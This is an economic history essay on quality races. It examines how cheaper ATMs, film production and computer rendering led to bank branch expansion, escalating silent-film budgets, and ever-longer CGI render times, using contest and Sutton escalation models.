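National teller employment held up slightly better. Between 1985 and 2002 the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). Teller employment therefore grew by 5 per cent in 17 years, well below the growth of American employment as a whole. It had grown much faster before most of the machines arrived, from just under 300,000 in 1970, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine*.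 The popular story that cash machines created teller jobs is therefore overstated.

In a talk quoted in Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen attributes the branch expansion partly to deregulation, as well as to cheaper branches. Most American households already had a bank account, so a new branch would have taken many of its customers from other banks. This makes branch expansion a much better candidate for a quality race than housework, although a bank with no rivals might also have opened more branches if each one cost less and brought in enough new deposits.

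Customers still benefited from the spending, since a nearby branch is useful even if every bank has one, and cash machines let them withdraw money at night. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* describes the machines as an improved service that was expensive to provide, because banks had to buy and maintain the computer systems behind it. The machines also let banks reach customers far from their branches, which made more price competition possible. Some of the saving may therefore have reached customers through lower fees or better interest rates.

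### Why the branches stopped protecting tellers

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the same survey for November 2004, May 2011, May 2020 and May 2023.

| Year | Bank tellers in the United States | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | |
| 2004 | 573,740 | +9% |
| 2011 | 544,150 | −5% |
| 2020 | 423,570 | −22% |
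| 2023 | 340,820 | −20% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not expect the fall in teller employment. An early edition of *Tellers*, part of its guide to occupations, put employment at 560,000 in 2010 and predicted growth of 1 per cent by 2020. The 2026 edition puts employment at 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035.

Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, blames mobile banking. Phones made the trip to the bank unnecessary, whereas cash machines had automated only one task there. Changes in the law helped. A 2000 act gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink, and the Check 21 Act of 2003 helped make it possible to deposit a cheque by phone, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*. The share of customers who banked mainly at a branch fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. An extra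 branch then attracted far fewer customers, however cheap it was to run.

Mobile banking explains the steep fall in teller numbers after 2010 better than the small fall before it. Between 2004 and 2011, few people could deposit a cheque by phone, and the financial crisis had hit the banks. Branch closures do not explain the whole decline. The number of branches fell by 19 per cent between 2014 and 2024, according to a Federal Reserve study cited in eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, while the number of tellers fell by 37 per cent between 2011 and 2023. If those periods are roughly comparable, the average number of tellers per branch fell by more than a fifth.

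Demand for cotton weavers fell when people had most of the cloth they wanted, but demand for tellers fell because people who still wanted to move money no longer needed a teller nearby to do it. Banks went on competing, and Schickling notes that digital banking created work for cybersecurity analysts, payment engineers and digital product managers. A teller who had kept her job through 30 years of cash machines was unlikely to be qualified for those jobs.

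## Silent film, 1909–1927, and the theory of spending races

In 1909 an American film cost between $550 and $1,100 to make, in 1927 dollars. By 1927 the average feature film from the Fox studio cost $106,000, in 1913 dollars. A dollar bought more in 1913 than in 1927, so the real gap is wider than the gap between these figures. Both costs come from Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* (2003).

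Silent film is very different from cotton or light because almost all of its cost went into making the first copy. Bakker's *Sunk costs and the dynamics of creative industries* (2012) uses American film in the 1910s as its main example of a quality race.

### From short films to features

In the early 1910s, cinemas showed a series of comedies, newsreels, travelogues and dramas, each up to 15 minutes long. Producers sold films by the foot, and production costs varied little from film to film. Most audiences saw them in nickelodeons, small cinemas that charged five or ten cents.

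Adolph Zukor, who owned fourteen nickelodeons, noticed that an unusually long film from the French company Pathé, a hand-coloured Passion play, drew customers for months. Producers told him they were too busy with short films to make long ones. So in 1909 he sold his cinemas and spent about three years studying the business, often sitting in the front row and watching the audience. In 1911 he advanced $35,000 for a film starring the French actress Sarah Bernhardt. It grossed about $60,000, which did not cover its costs, but Zukor thought the lesson was worth the loss. His company became the core of Paramount, the market leader for the rest of the decade.

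Other producers learned from Italian epics. *Dante's Inferno* ran for two weeks in New York and Boston, in rented theatres with 1,000 seats, at $1 a ticket, while an ordinary American film ran for two days. By the end of 1913 a cinema paid about $45 for six days of short films and $50 for a single night of a top feature. Ticket prices rose too. In 1914 the newer cinemas charged 10 to 20 cents for a feature, and a few years later the best pictures cost 25 cents or more.

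In 1915 Walter Irwin, who managed distribution for a group of producers, calculated what a better film was worth to a cinema. A cinema that changed its ordinary features daily took in $300 a day, spent $25 on film rental and $50 on advertising, and made a profit of $125. If it doubled both kinds of spending and showed one well-publicised film all week, it would take in $550 a day and make a profit of $300. Irwin had films to sell, so he was not neutral, but many cinema owners were finding the same thing.

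At first producers got little of this extra money because they sold their films outright or rented them for a flat fee, and the cinema kept whatever a better film added to ticket sales. Paramount changed that by paying its producers 65 per cent of rentals, the money a distributor collects from cinemas. It then began charging the larger cinemas a percentage of their takings. A producer who spent more on a better film now received part of the extra revenue, and Bakker thinks escalating budgets could hardly have been profitable without this change.

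### Budgets grow faster than receipts

The figures below are Bakker's, in 1913 dollars.

| | Start | End | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, average cost of a feature | $13,000 (1914) | $106,000 (1927) | 8.2 |
| Cecil B. DeMille at Paramount, average cost of a film | $15,000 (1913) | $128,000 (1920) | 8.5 |
| Warner Brothers, average cost of a film | $90,000 (1922) | $168,000 (1927) | 1.9 |
| Fox, total spending on production | $92,000 (1914) | $4 million (1917) | 43 |

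Fox's average cost per film rose eightfold between 1914 and 1927, while its gross rentals only doubled. If the rentals are also per film, production's share of rentals roughly quadrupled. This suggests a spending race and not just a growing audience.

However, Fox at first grew mostly by making more films, and the big increase in spending per film came later. Between 1914 and 1917, its total spending rose 43-fold but its average cost per film rose only 2.5-fold, which implies about 18 times as many films.

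The industry-wide figures are less reliable. Bakker says the average cost of a film rose by 38 per cent between 1919 and 1921, but he gives the amounts as $24,000 and $57,000, which is a rise of 138 per cent. Total spending on production rose by only about a third in those two years, so the larger rise would mean that the number of films fell by nearly half. At least one of the figures is probably wrong. Between 1921 and 1927 the average cost grew by 14 per cent a year and total spending by 10 per cent, so the number of films must have fallen by 3 or 4 per cent a year.

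Some of the money clearly bought more work. At the American Film Manufacturing Company, the average film had 14 shots in 1911 and over 400 in 1918. Films became nearly six times as long, but shots per reel still rose about fivefold. These estimates rest on only eleven films from one company.

Some of the rise in film budgets went to the same people at higher pay. Charlie Chaplin earned $150 a week in 1913 and about $13,000 in 1918, according to Bakker's *Time and Productivity Growth in Services* (2009). By the 1920s and 1930s, the actors, the director and the story accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of a typical Hollywood budget. Without a price series for a fixed piece of film-making, such as a day's shooting with a given cast, we can't separate how much of the rise in budgets went to more work and how much to higher pay.

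### Why a cheap film could not win on price

A studio that stayed out of the race might have expected to survive by charging less. Bakker uses an imaginary cinema to show why this was so hard. The cinema can sell 39,200 hours of viewing a week at five cents an hour, and its rent, staff and other fixed costs come to $500. An expensive film fills every seat and rents for $1,200, which leaves the cinema a profit of $260:

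$1,960 − $1,200 − $500 = $260.

A film made for half the money fills half the seats, so it brings in $980. To match the profit on the expensive film, the cinema can pay no more than $220 for it:

$980 − $220 − $500 = $260.

The expensive film costs twice as much to make as the cheaper one and earns more than five times the rental. A film that filled only a quarter of the seats would lose the cinema money even if the producer charged no rental. The example assumes that doubling a budget doubles the audience, which did not happen for many real films.

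Spending a little more than before was also risky. Triangle, a studio founded in 1915, hired famous stage actors for films of classic plays and spent about $30,000 on each picture, when Paramount was spending $65,000 to $75,000. It was in receivership by early 1919. The Balboa company in California tried to make as many reasonably good films as it could, and went bankrupt in 1917 with 17 of them unreleased. Their budgets were only part of the reason they failed, since Triangle's films were also poorly suited to American tastes and Balboa had no distribution network of its own.

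### European studios and the First World War

European companies had at times supplied as much as 60 per cent of the American market. Film was Italy's fourth-largest export industry before the First World War, according to Bakker's *The Economic History of the International Film Industry*. But the European share of American releases fell from about half in 1910 to about 20 per cent on the eve of the war and 5 per cent by its end. The share fell during the war because the market grew, while European companies released as much footage in the United States in 1919 as in 1914.

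Thompson (1985), in *Exporting Entertainment*, gives the war as the more traditional explanation. It severely cut film production in France, then the largest producer, and American exporters filled the gap. They also opened their own offices abroad, having previously sold mainly through agents in London. Thompson considers Australia and South America the decisive markets, because European producers depended on export income that they lost there. After the war, the huge American home market kept the United States ahead, since many American films had covered their costs at home before they were exported.

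Bakker replies that the European decline began around 1910, too early for the war to have caused it. The war did not destroy demand in Europe either, since French cinemas took 2.5 times as much money in 1919 as in 1914. Markets outside Europe and the United States made up at most a tenth of the world total, so losing them could not have ruined European producers. Pathé made a profit in every year from 1911 to 1919 except 1914, and its Singapore office had its best results during the war. In neutral Sweden, where a local industry might have been expected to thrive, the American share of the market rose from 5 per cent in 1913 to 81 per cent in 1919.

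The timing also counts against Bakker's own explanation, because he dates the jump in budgets to roughly 1913–18, after the fall around 1910. A simpler explanation for that fall is the Motion Picture Patents Company, a trust led by Edison that began operating in late 1908 and tried to monopolise American distribution. Only one of its eight members, Pathé, was European. The Swedish figures are also ambiguous, because a country that could no longer get enough French films would have bought American ones.

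The two accounts overlap. Bakker accepts that the war kept European firms from raising the capital to compete, and thinks a more balanced industry might have emerged if budgets had escalated in peacetime. The race probably raised the cost of staying in business just when the war left European firms least able to pay it. Some were also unwilling to pay it. In 1914, Léon Gaumont told his American manager to spend no more than $10,000 on the whole year's production, when the leading American companies were spending at least that much on a single film.

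### A contest for a fixed prize

Three simple models help to explain when a saving ends up in larger budgets, and each isolates a different cause. The simplest is a contest, in the form that the economist Gordon Tullock made standard. Suppose *n* studios compete for a prize worth *V*, and each receives a share equal to its share of the total effort. A unit of effort costs *c*. A studio that makes *x* units, while its rivals together make *R*, earns

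profit = *V* × *x* / (*x* + *R*) − *c* × *x*.

One more unit of effort adds *V* × *R* / (*x* + *R*)² to the studio's winnings and *c* to its costs. It keeps adding effort until the two are equal. If all the studios are alike, *R* is (*n* − 1)*x* and total effort is *nx*, so the condition becomes

*V* × (*n* − 1) / (*n*² × *x*) = *c*.

Multiplying both sides by *x* gives each studio's spending:

*c* × *x* = *V* × (*n* − 1) / *n*².

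The cost of effort does not appear on the right-hand side, so it does not affect how much each studio spends. With a prize of $100 million and four studios, each spends $100 million × 3/16 = $18.75 million. If effort is measured in shots and each shot costs $50,000, that pays for 375 shots. If the cost per shot falls to $25,000, it pays for 750. Each studio still wins $25 million and makes a profit of $6.25 million, so the whole saving goes into more shots.

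A studio does gain if it gets the cheaper technology before its rivals. Suppose two studios each spend $25 million competing for a $100 million prize, and one of them halves its costs. Both now spend $22.2 million, and the studio with lower costs takes two thirds of the prize. Once the other studio halves its costs too, each goes back to spending $25 million for half the prize.

So in this model cheaper effort leaves budgets unchanged, but a larger prize could raise them, as could a prize that depends more sensitively on effort. If shares depend on effort raised to the power *r*, each studio spends *r* times as much as it would if *r* were 1, so raising *r* from 1 to 1.2 increases the budget from $18.75 million to $22.5 million.

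Fox's budgets rose eightfold while its rentals only doubled, so a larger prize explains at most a quarter of the final level of spending. More rivals could not fully explain the rest, because spending as a share of receipts is *r* × (*n* − 1) / *n*, which only doubles when the number of rivals, *n*, goes from two to unlimited. In this model, receipts must also have become much more sensitive to what a studio spent (a higher *r*). That fits what Zukor and the cinema owners had discovered, and the new percentage contracts passed more of that sensitivity on to producers.

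### How much one firm spends on quality

A better film can bring in people who would otherwise have stayed at home, so film studios do not compete for a fixed prize. In 1954 Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published a rule that allows for this. A firm sells *q* units at price *p*, each unit costs *m* to supply, and the firm spends *A* on quality or advertising. Its profit is (*p* − *m*) × *q* − *A*.

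Rearranging the earlier formula for the most profitable price, with *e* as the price elasticity, gives the margin as a share of the price:

(*p* − *m*) / *p* = 1 / *e*.

The firm also raises *A* until the last dollar spent on quality brings in one dollar of extra margin:

(*p* − *m*) × (extra units sold per extra dollar of *A*) = 1.

Let *h* be the percentage rise in sales when spending on quality rises by one per cent. The extra units per dollar are then *h* × *q* / *A*. Putting that into the second condition, and replacing the margin with *p* / *e* from the first, gives

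*A* / (*p* × *q*) = *h* / *e*.

Spending on quality, as a share of revenue, equals the quality-spending elasticity (*h*) divided by the price elasticity (*e*). If *h* is 0.4 and *e* is 2, a studio with revenue of $100 million spends $20 million on quality.

Suppose the cost of work on quality halves, and sales respond to the amount of work with the same elasticity as before. Even without rivals, the studio would still spend 20 per cent of its revenue on quality. That money would buy at least twice as much work, and if the better films sold more tickets, the studio's budget would rise along with its revenue.

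Competition affects spending through the elasticities. If three quarters of the extra sales in this example come from other studios, a single owner of all the studios would count only the remaining quarter, and *h* would be 0.1. That owner would also face less elastic demand, because audiences could not switch to a rival when prices rose. If *e* were 1.25, the owner would spend 8 per cent of revenue on quality, so competition accounts for the other 12 percentage points.

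The rule can be applied roughly to Irwin's figures. Doubling the cinema's spending raised its sales by 83 per cent, which implies an *h* of about 0.87 if ticket prices stayed the same. The cinema spent only 25 per cent of its revenue on films and advertising. Under the rule, a share that low would be justified only if *e* were about 3.5. Unless audiences were that sensitive to price, cinemas had good reason to pay for better films, as they went on to do.

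### Why a growing market sets off escalation

The Dorfman–Steiner rule takes the firm's market as given. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examines how quality spending affects the number of firms, and tests its theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Some unrecoverable costs are exogenous, meaning that technology fixes them at about the same level for every firm. Others, such as a film's budget, are endogenous, meaning that each firm chooses how much to spend. A larger market has room for more firms if unrecoverable costs are exogenous, but if they are endogenous, the existing firms may spend more instead.

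Which of these happens depends on the escalation parameter, which Sutton calls alpha. As Bakker states it,

alpha = (escalator's profit / industry sales) / (escalator's spending / average spending),

where sales and average spending are the levels before anyone escalates. In the example below, profit means profit before subtracting the escalator's own spending on the film.

Suppose the average studio spends $1 million, and a studio that spent $4 million would earn 40 per cent of the industry's sales. Alpha is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. If the industry's sales are $5 million, the escalator earns $2 million on its $4 million and loses money. If sales are $20 million, it earns $8 million and comes out $4 million ahead. It breaks even when sales are $10 million. In general, escalation pays when

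alpha × industry sales > average spending.

Growth in the market raises the left-hand side, because a 40 per cent share of a larger market is worth more.

A productivity gain has the same effect by lowering the right-hand side of the inequality. If a film of the old standard now costs $500,000, outspending everyone else becomes profitable once sales reach $5 million instead of $10 million. Producers then outspend one another until the inequality no longer holds. With sales of $20 million and an alpha of 0.1, average spending must reach at least $2 million. Cheaper production does not lower this minimum as long as it leaves alpha and total sales unchanged.

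The same inequality limits the number of firms. If every studio has to spend at least a tenth of the industry's sales, those sales can support no more than ten similar studios, however large the market grows. American film broadly fits this pattern. As the market grew, the combined share of the four largest producers fell to around 20 per cent, stopped falling in the mid-1910s, and then rose.

Bakker argues that alpha also rose in these years because of the feature film, the merging of local entertainment markets into national and international ones, percentage contracts, and the growing share of features among all films shown. The share of features matters because outspending rivals gains a firm little where customers want different things. Sutton's example is flow meters, which use separate technologies, so a better meter of one kind takes few customers from makers of the others. Bakker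 says that newsreels, cartoons and colour films each had a short quality race of their own, which ended when more spending stopped bringing in more sales.

However, Bakker inferred the rise in alpha indirectly, from the same behaviour of prices, budgets and firms that a higher alpha is supposed to explain. The rentals that cinemas paid for features are better evidence, because they show that higher-quality films were earning more before most studios had raised their budgets.

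### Which savings reach the price

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, set out a simple version of Sutton's model in which buyers spend a fixed total on the product. If quality is fixed, the number of firms and the price are

number of firms = √(total sales / cost of entry)

price = marginal cost × *n* / (*n* − 1).

Suppose buyers spend $160 million, entry costs $10 million, and marginal cost is $6. The market supports four firms, and the price is $8. As with the video game on disc, a 10 per cent cut in marginal cost lowers the price by 10 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in the entry cost leaves the price unchanged, because a fifth firm still could not recover $9 million. The four firms each keep the $1 million saving. A fifth firm enters only when the entry cost falls to $6.4 million, and the price then drops to $7.50.

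Competition on quality can prevent that entry, because the existing firms spend the saving first. The table applies Ford and Stern's formulas and example values to a market ten times the size at which firms begin to compete on quality. The starting level is 100 in every column except the last. The model allows fractions of a firm.

| | Price | Quality | Spending per firm | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
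| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Marginal cost halves | 50 | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Cost of improving quality halves | 101 | 141 | 105 | 2.6 |

In the model, halving marginal cost halves the price and leaves quality unchanged. If quality instead becomes cheaper to produce, it rises by 41 per cent, firms spend slightly more than before, and the price does not fall. The contrast is this sharp partly because everyone in the model judges products by quality divided by price.

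New firms can enter the market where buyers' tastes differ, because a cheap film that appeals strongly to a small audience does not need to outdo an expensive one. Bakker (2012) finds that entertainment industries often split into a few heavily promoted products with large budgets and very many cheap ones, each with a small market share. Cheaper production can then bring in many new firms at the low-budget end without changing the leaders' budgets or prices.

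Film also shows that a fall in marginal cost can start a race to spend more on the first copy. Performers had to appear every night in a live show but only once for a film, so film made an hour of entertainment much cheaper to supply. Moving pictures in Boston cost 10 cents in 1909, when an opera ticket cost $2. One good performance could also earn money in thousands of cinemas at once, which made it worth spending far more on. Audiences paid less when they switched from the stage to the screen, but films became more expensive to make and, between about 1905 and 1917, to see.

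### A test in supermarkets

If Sutton is right, the same pattern should appear in other industries where firms can buy quality with fixed spending. Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, tested this on American food shops. Supermarkets are a good candidate for escalation because they invest heavily in large stores and a wide selection, whereas small grocery shops compete mostly on location.

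Ellickson estimated the lowest combined share that the four largest firms could have in a market of any given size. For supermarkets, this minimum stayed above 30 per cent however large the city, in both 1972 and 1998. For small grocery shops, it fell below 10 per cent. In a later version, *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* (2007), he found that four to six chains took most of the sales in markets of every size. Bigger cities had more firms, but the additional ones ran low-quality stores.

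Concentration alone does not show that firms are racing. In Sutton's basic model, as Ellickson points out, a firm responds to a rival's higher quality by choosing *lower* quality. The leading firms all spend heavily because it is profitable, not to keep up with each other. Under a different relationship between quality and price, each firm raises its quality when its rivals raise theirs.

Ellickson therefore looked at how stores responded to their neighbours, using a store's size as a measure of its quality. Large stores might stand near each other because local shoppers like them, so he used the size of each rival's stores in other areas to predict the size of its local stores. Supermarkets with high-quality rivals nearby still chose higher quality. This is closer to direct evidence of a race than anything available for silent film, where budgets, audiences and pay all rose together. It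 is not conclusive, because shoppers in neighbouring areas may have similar tastes, and floor space misses much of a store's quality.

### Whether buyers gain

Ford and Stern argue that fewer firms and higher budgets often don't leave customers worse off. They measure buyers' welfare by quality divided by price, and find that it keeps rising as the market grows, even after firms start to escalate their spending and their number falls. With their example values, a tenfold increase in market size raises the price by 9 per cent and triples quality. In *Supermarkets as a Natural Oligopoly*, Ellickson similarly describes a few powerful chains that offer high quality at low prices.

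This result treats all quality as a real benefit, although some improvements may only offset those of rivals. In the four-studio contest, up to $75 million of a $100 million prize could be wasted this way. The welfare measure also gives no value to variety, so the disappearance of most European films from American cinemas would not count as a loss.

There is fairly good evidence that filmgoers gained, at least early on. In the summer of 1914, smaller cinemas still offered eight or nine reels of short films for five cents, but people paid two to four times as much to see a feature elsewhere, so they evidently thought it was better. Bakker (2009) estimates that between 1900 and 1938 the working time needed to pay for an hour of entertainment fell from over two hours to about ten minutes, and that the average American's consumption rose eighteenfold. Most of that change came from replacing live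 performance with film, and would have happened to some extent even if films had been made much more cheaply.

The benefit to audiences from later budget increases is harder to measure. By the 1920s features had displaced the old programmes of short films, leaving no cheap alternative against which to judge how much filmgoers valued the extra spending. Some of the money went into better sets, photography and editing. Some went to stars whom several studios wanted at once, and paying Chaplin $13,000 a week instead of $1,250 did not make him funnier.

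## Computer-generated effects and film budgets, 1990–2026

The cost of making a given computer-generated image has clearly collapsed, which makes spending on these images easier to interpret than silent-film budgets, for which there is no price series for a fixed piece of film-making. A gigabyte of computer memory cost about $500,000 in mid-1985 and less than $200 in 2005, according to *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Pharr, 2018), which opens a journal issue on the rendering software that film studios use. Processors also became much faster, so by 2005 a studio could have reproduced the best computer images of 1985 for a tiny fraction of the original cost.

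Studios have used faster computers to make more complicated images. Most of the computing goes into rendering, in which a computer works out the colour of every pixel in a frame from a description of the objects, surfaces and lights in the scene. Jim Blinn, who animated the Voyager 2 flyby of Saturn in 1981, observed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant". *A Brief History of Physically Based Rendering* gives two reasons for this pattern, known as Blinn's law. A studio has to finish a set number of frames by a deadline, which limits the computing time for each one. Film-makers have also always wanted better images than their computers could produce, so they use a faster computer to render a more complex scene rather than to finish the old one sooner.

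### Seven hours a frame

| Year | Image | Rendering time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | *Tron* | up to 6 hours |
| 1985 | Two spheres, 256 × 256 pixels | 7 hours |
| 1987 | A detailed scene, 1,024 × 768 pixels | 6.5 hours |
| 1995 | *Toy Story* | 2 to 13 hours, about 7 on average |
| 2013 | *Monsters University* | 29 hours |
| 2020 | A typical Pixar frame | at least 50 processor hours |

The *Tron* figure comes from Cartoon Brew's *Computer Animation Before 'Toy Story'*, and the next two from Pharr. The *Toy Story* figures come from a Sun Microsystems press release that mailing-list user amp (1995) reposted in *toy story*. The release gives 800,000 computer hours for 114,000 frames, or about 7 hours a frame. It also gives 43 years as the time a single processor would have needed, which is a little over 3 hours a frame, so the average is rough. The last two figures come from Pixar staff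 quoted in GamesBeat's *Creating a creature with 5.5M pieces of animated hair* and in Machine Learning Times.

Rendering time per frame barely changed from 1982 to 1995, as Blinn's law predicts, but then increased severalfold. Studios can use more processor hours on a frame without missing their deadlines by dividing the work among more processors. Fortune (2015) reported that Pixar used about 3,000 processors for *The Incredibles* and *Cars* in the mid-2000s, and about 20,000 for *Monsters University* and *Inside Out* a decade later.

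The time a studio takes to render a whole film has changed much less. 800,000 hours of work takes about 16 weeks on *Toy Story*'s 300 processors. In 2016 DreamWorks Animation was running 10,000 processor cores day and night for about six months to make one film, according to Magzter's *The Tech Of Shrek*. That is over 30 times as many processors as *Toy Story* used, each far faster than those of 1995.

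### Shrek's Law

DreamWorks staff had their own version of Blinn's law, which they called Shrek's Law: each sequel needs twice as many processor hours as the film before.

| Film | Processor hours |
|---|---|
| *Shrek* (2001) | 5 million |
| *Shrek 2* (2004) | 10 million |
| *Shrek the Third* (2007) | 20 million |
| *Kung Fu Panda* (2008) | 25 million |
| *Shrek Forever After* (2010) | 46 million |
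| A typical DreamWorks film, 2013 | 80 million |
| A typical DreamWorks film, 2016 | 75 million |

The figures for the first three films come from Rowe's *DreamWorks Animation "Shrek the Third"*, and those for the later films come from Studio Daily's *DreamWorks Charges Into the Next Dimension* (2008), Computer Graphics World's *HP Technology Helps DreamWorks Animation Bring Shrek Forever After in 3D*, Greengard and Magzter. The figures cover all the computing for a film, including tests and discarded versions, so dividing them by the number of frames would not give the time per finished frame.

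Rowe compares the doubling every three years with the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months. By that rule, a processor in 2007 did about 16 times as much work in an hour as one in 2001. *Shrek the Third* used four times as many hours as *Shrek*, so it took about 64 times as much computing, which is a Jevons effect.

Shrek's Law did not last. From 2009 DreamWorks released all its films in stereoscopic 3D, which needs a separate image for each eye. Ed Leonard, its chief technology officer, told Studio Daily that this "effectively doubles" the rendering. On that estimate, *Shrek Forever After* would have needed about 23 million rendering hours without 3D, hardly more than *Shrek the Third*. If the doubling under Shrek's Law had continued from 2010, a film in 2016 would have needed about 184 million hours, but the actual figure was well under half that.

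The extra computing did change what audiences saw. In *Shrek 2*, a shot of several seconds in which Prince Charming tosses his hair took months of work, according to eWeek's *Shrek and Crew Return with Realism*. In *Shrek the Third*, everyone from the princesses to Merlin had individually styled hair. Almost every scene of the third film also simulated light bouncing from one surface to another, which the first *Shrek* did not do. Pixar's furry monster Sulley had 1.1 million hairs in *Monsters, Inc.* (2001) and 5.5 million in *Monsters University*, Fortune reports. The earlier film had one costume, a child's T-shirt, and the later one had 127 garments, according to Computer Graphics World's *Back to School*.

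Even so, the studios had to ration difficult shots. In DreamWorks' *Over the Hedge*, animators could include only four hugs per sequence, because a scene became much more complex when two furry animals touched.

None of this proves that the studios were racing each other. Leonard's explanation, that "there's never enough computing to satisfy the artistic appetite of our filmmakers", could be true of a studio with no competitors. Under the Dorfman–Steiner rule, a studio without rivals can also have reason to keep its quality budget up. Blinn's law would therefore look much the same without rivalry. Rivalry probably still played some part, because Pixar and DreamWorks sold films to the same families and each could see what the other had achieved with fur and water.

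### When faster tools change the work

Faster computers can also save artists' time, but *The Workflow Scale: Why 5x Faster Might Not Be Enough* (Enderton and Wexler, 2011) argues that the effect depends on the size of the speed-up. The paper divides computer response times into ranges, called workflow regimes, within which artists work in much the same way. A modest speed-up stays within the range, and artists soon use up the gain by building more complex scenes, as Blinn's law predicts. A speed-up large enough to move the artist into a new range brings a sudden improvement in both efficiency and the final image. Both authors worked for Nvidia, which sells graphics chips.

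At Pixar, for example, an artist who moved one light in a scene used to wait about 33 minutes to see the result. An artist who waited each time could make 14 attempts in an eight-hour day. A computer five times as fast would cut the wait to nearly seven minutes, which is still long enough to go and do something else. *Lpics* (Pellacini, Vidimče and colleagues, 2005) describes a Pixar system that cut the wait from 33 minutes to about a tenth of a second by showing a close approximation of the finished frame.

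Pixar used the system on two feature films. Pellacini and colleagues, who built it, judged that it greatly sped up lighting and made artists more productive and more expressive. They did not say how much of the benefit went into shorter schedules and how much into better lighting, but their account is consistent with the claim that even a very large speed-up goes partly into quality.

Some of the growth in processor hours also replaced human work. In the 2000s studios began to adopt path tracing, a method that follows rays of light as they bounce around a scene. It needs a lot of computing, but it produces realistic shadows and reflected light automatically, so artists no longer have to adjust shadow settings by hand or imitate bounced light with extra light sources. A rough image made from a few rays is also good enough for directors to review the animation. Pharr notes that a studio may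 therefore need to render the computationally intensive final version of a frame only once, instead of several times as before.

Processors became cheaper while artists did not, so studios had good reason to use more computing even if they didn't want to improve the film. The rise in processor hours therefore overstates how much of the productivity gain went into quality. The number of people working on a film is a better measure, because studios find it harder to save money on their pay.

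### More effects artists on the biggest films

Gowanlock (2020) counted the technical credits in the 15 live-action films with the highest budgets each year. Using these counts, Davies, Siddique and colleagues (2025) report in *AI and the creative industries* that credits rose dramatically in every category of visual effects between 1990 and 2010. Compositing, which means combining separately made elements into one image, became the most common job. If studios had used better software mainly to make the same effects with fewer people, the number of credits should have fallen.

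Credits are an imperfect measure of work, because an artist who spent two weeks on a film counts as much as one who spent two years, and studios may have become more willing to list junior staff. The 15 most expensive films are also the most likely to have increased their spending. Still, crediting habits alone would have to change a great deal to produce a sharp rise in every category.

Digital effects also replaced work done by hand. Phil Tippett, whom Steven Spielberg had hired to animate the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* (1993) by hand, said "I've just become extinct" when he saw the first computer tests. Davies and colleagues, whose research Netflix funded, say that computer effects needed heavy investment at first but eventually cost less than elaborate miniatures, painted backgrounds and mechanical creatures. The new technology therefore reduced the cost of effects that studios already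 knew how to make physically.

But expensive films kept using physical effects. In VFX Voice's *High Demand Streaming Tight Schedules Mark Industry Growth*, physical-effects supervisor Neil Corbould recalls that a visual-effects supervisor once predicted that the physical-effects trade would last five more years. Twenty-five years later, Corbould thought the trade was "probably stronger now than we've ever been". *2026 Oscar Contenders Blend the Storytelling Powers of Practical and Digital Effects* (Robertson, 2026) describes that year's leading effects films as combining physical and digital effects. A studio interested only in saving money would have replaced far more of the physical work.

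Smaller productions give the best evidence of a real saving. *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy (2001–2003), which used motion capture for Gollum, was then the most expensive set of films shot back to back. Davies and colleagues say that *District 9* achieved effects of similar quality in 2009 for a fraction of the cost. The comparison involves some judgement because the two productions needed different creatures and settings. But after six years of improvements in the tools, a much smaller film could evidently afford convincing digital characters.

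This is compatible with a quality race among the largest films. Suppose a leading studio spends $50 million on effects, and new tools then cut the cost of any given effect by three quarters. A smaller company can now buy the same effects for $12.5 million. If the leading studio raises its effects budget to $60 million, it gets 4.8 times as much work as before, and the smaller film still looks modest beside it. The smaller company saves money, even though the most expensive films now cost more.

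Job trends across the industry are harder to establish. Davies and colleagues found no long-run series on effects employment, so they used American employment in film and sound recording as a whole. It rose strongly in the 1990s, was broadly stable in the 2000s and rose again in the 2010s, while wages grew about as fast as in the rest of the economy. They conclude that technology probably did not reduce employment, but the total includes camera crews and recording engineers, so it could easily have risen even if most model makers lost their jobs.

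The American figures also exclude effects work done abroad. Overseas projects made up 10 per cent of South Korean effects work in 2010 and 56 per cent in 2017, and later included American films such as *Spider-Man: No Way Home*. Employment of effects artists on Hollywood films could therefore have grown faster than the American total.

### A larger market with less variety

Bakker finds in *How Hollywood survived* that, after inflation, the market for Hollywood films grew at least fifteenfold between 1948 and 2018 and spending on production grew fivefold. Over the same period, the variety of films fell by 30 per cent and concentration rose by 10 per cent. The combined share of the four largest firms reached its highest level since 1901.

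This result is strange because the industry had become much easier to enter. Setting up a film company had become much cheaper. Antitrust action had separated the studios from their cinemas, and television, video and the internet had each given newcomers another way to reach audiences. If the quality of films had not changed, a market 15 times as large should have supported many more films.

Bakker gives the same explanation as for silent film, that a larger market attracts new firms but also makes bigger budgets more profitable. Audiences strongly preferred better films, and extra spending improved films enough that higher budgets outweighed new entry. Bakker finds that this explains the industry's structure better than collusion or the advantages of large-scale distribution do.

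Production spending grew more slowly than the market, which complicates this account. If the market grew fifteenfold and production spending grew fivefold, production's share of the market fell by two thirds. At Fox in the silent era, by contrast, spending per film rose eightfold while rentals only doubled. The growth of the market after 1948 is more than enough to explain the higher spending, so the totals alone are not evidence that studios spent a growing share of their income to outdo each other.

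Spending per film also grew more slowly than the market per film. If the number of films fell by 30 per cent, as variety did, spending per film rose about sevenfold while the market per film rose more than twentyfold. If Sutton's escalation parameter had stayed constant, the minimum a firm needed to spend would have grown about fifteenfold. So either outspending rivals became less rewarding, or the studios of 1948 were already spending far more than the minimum.

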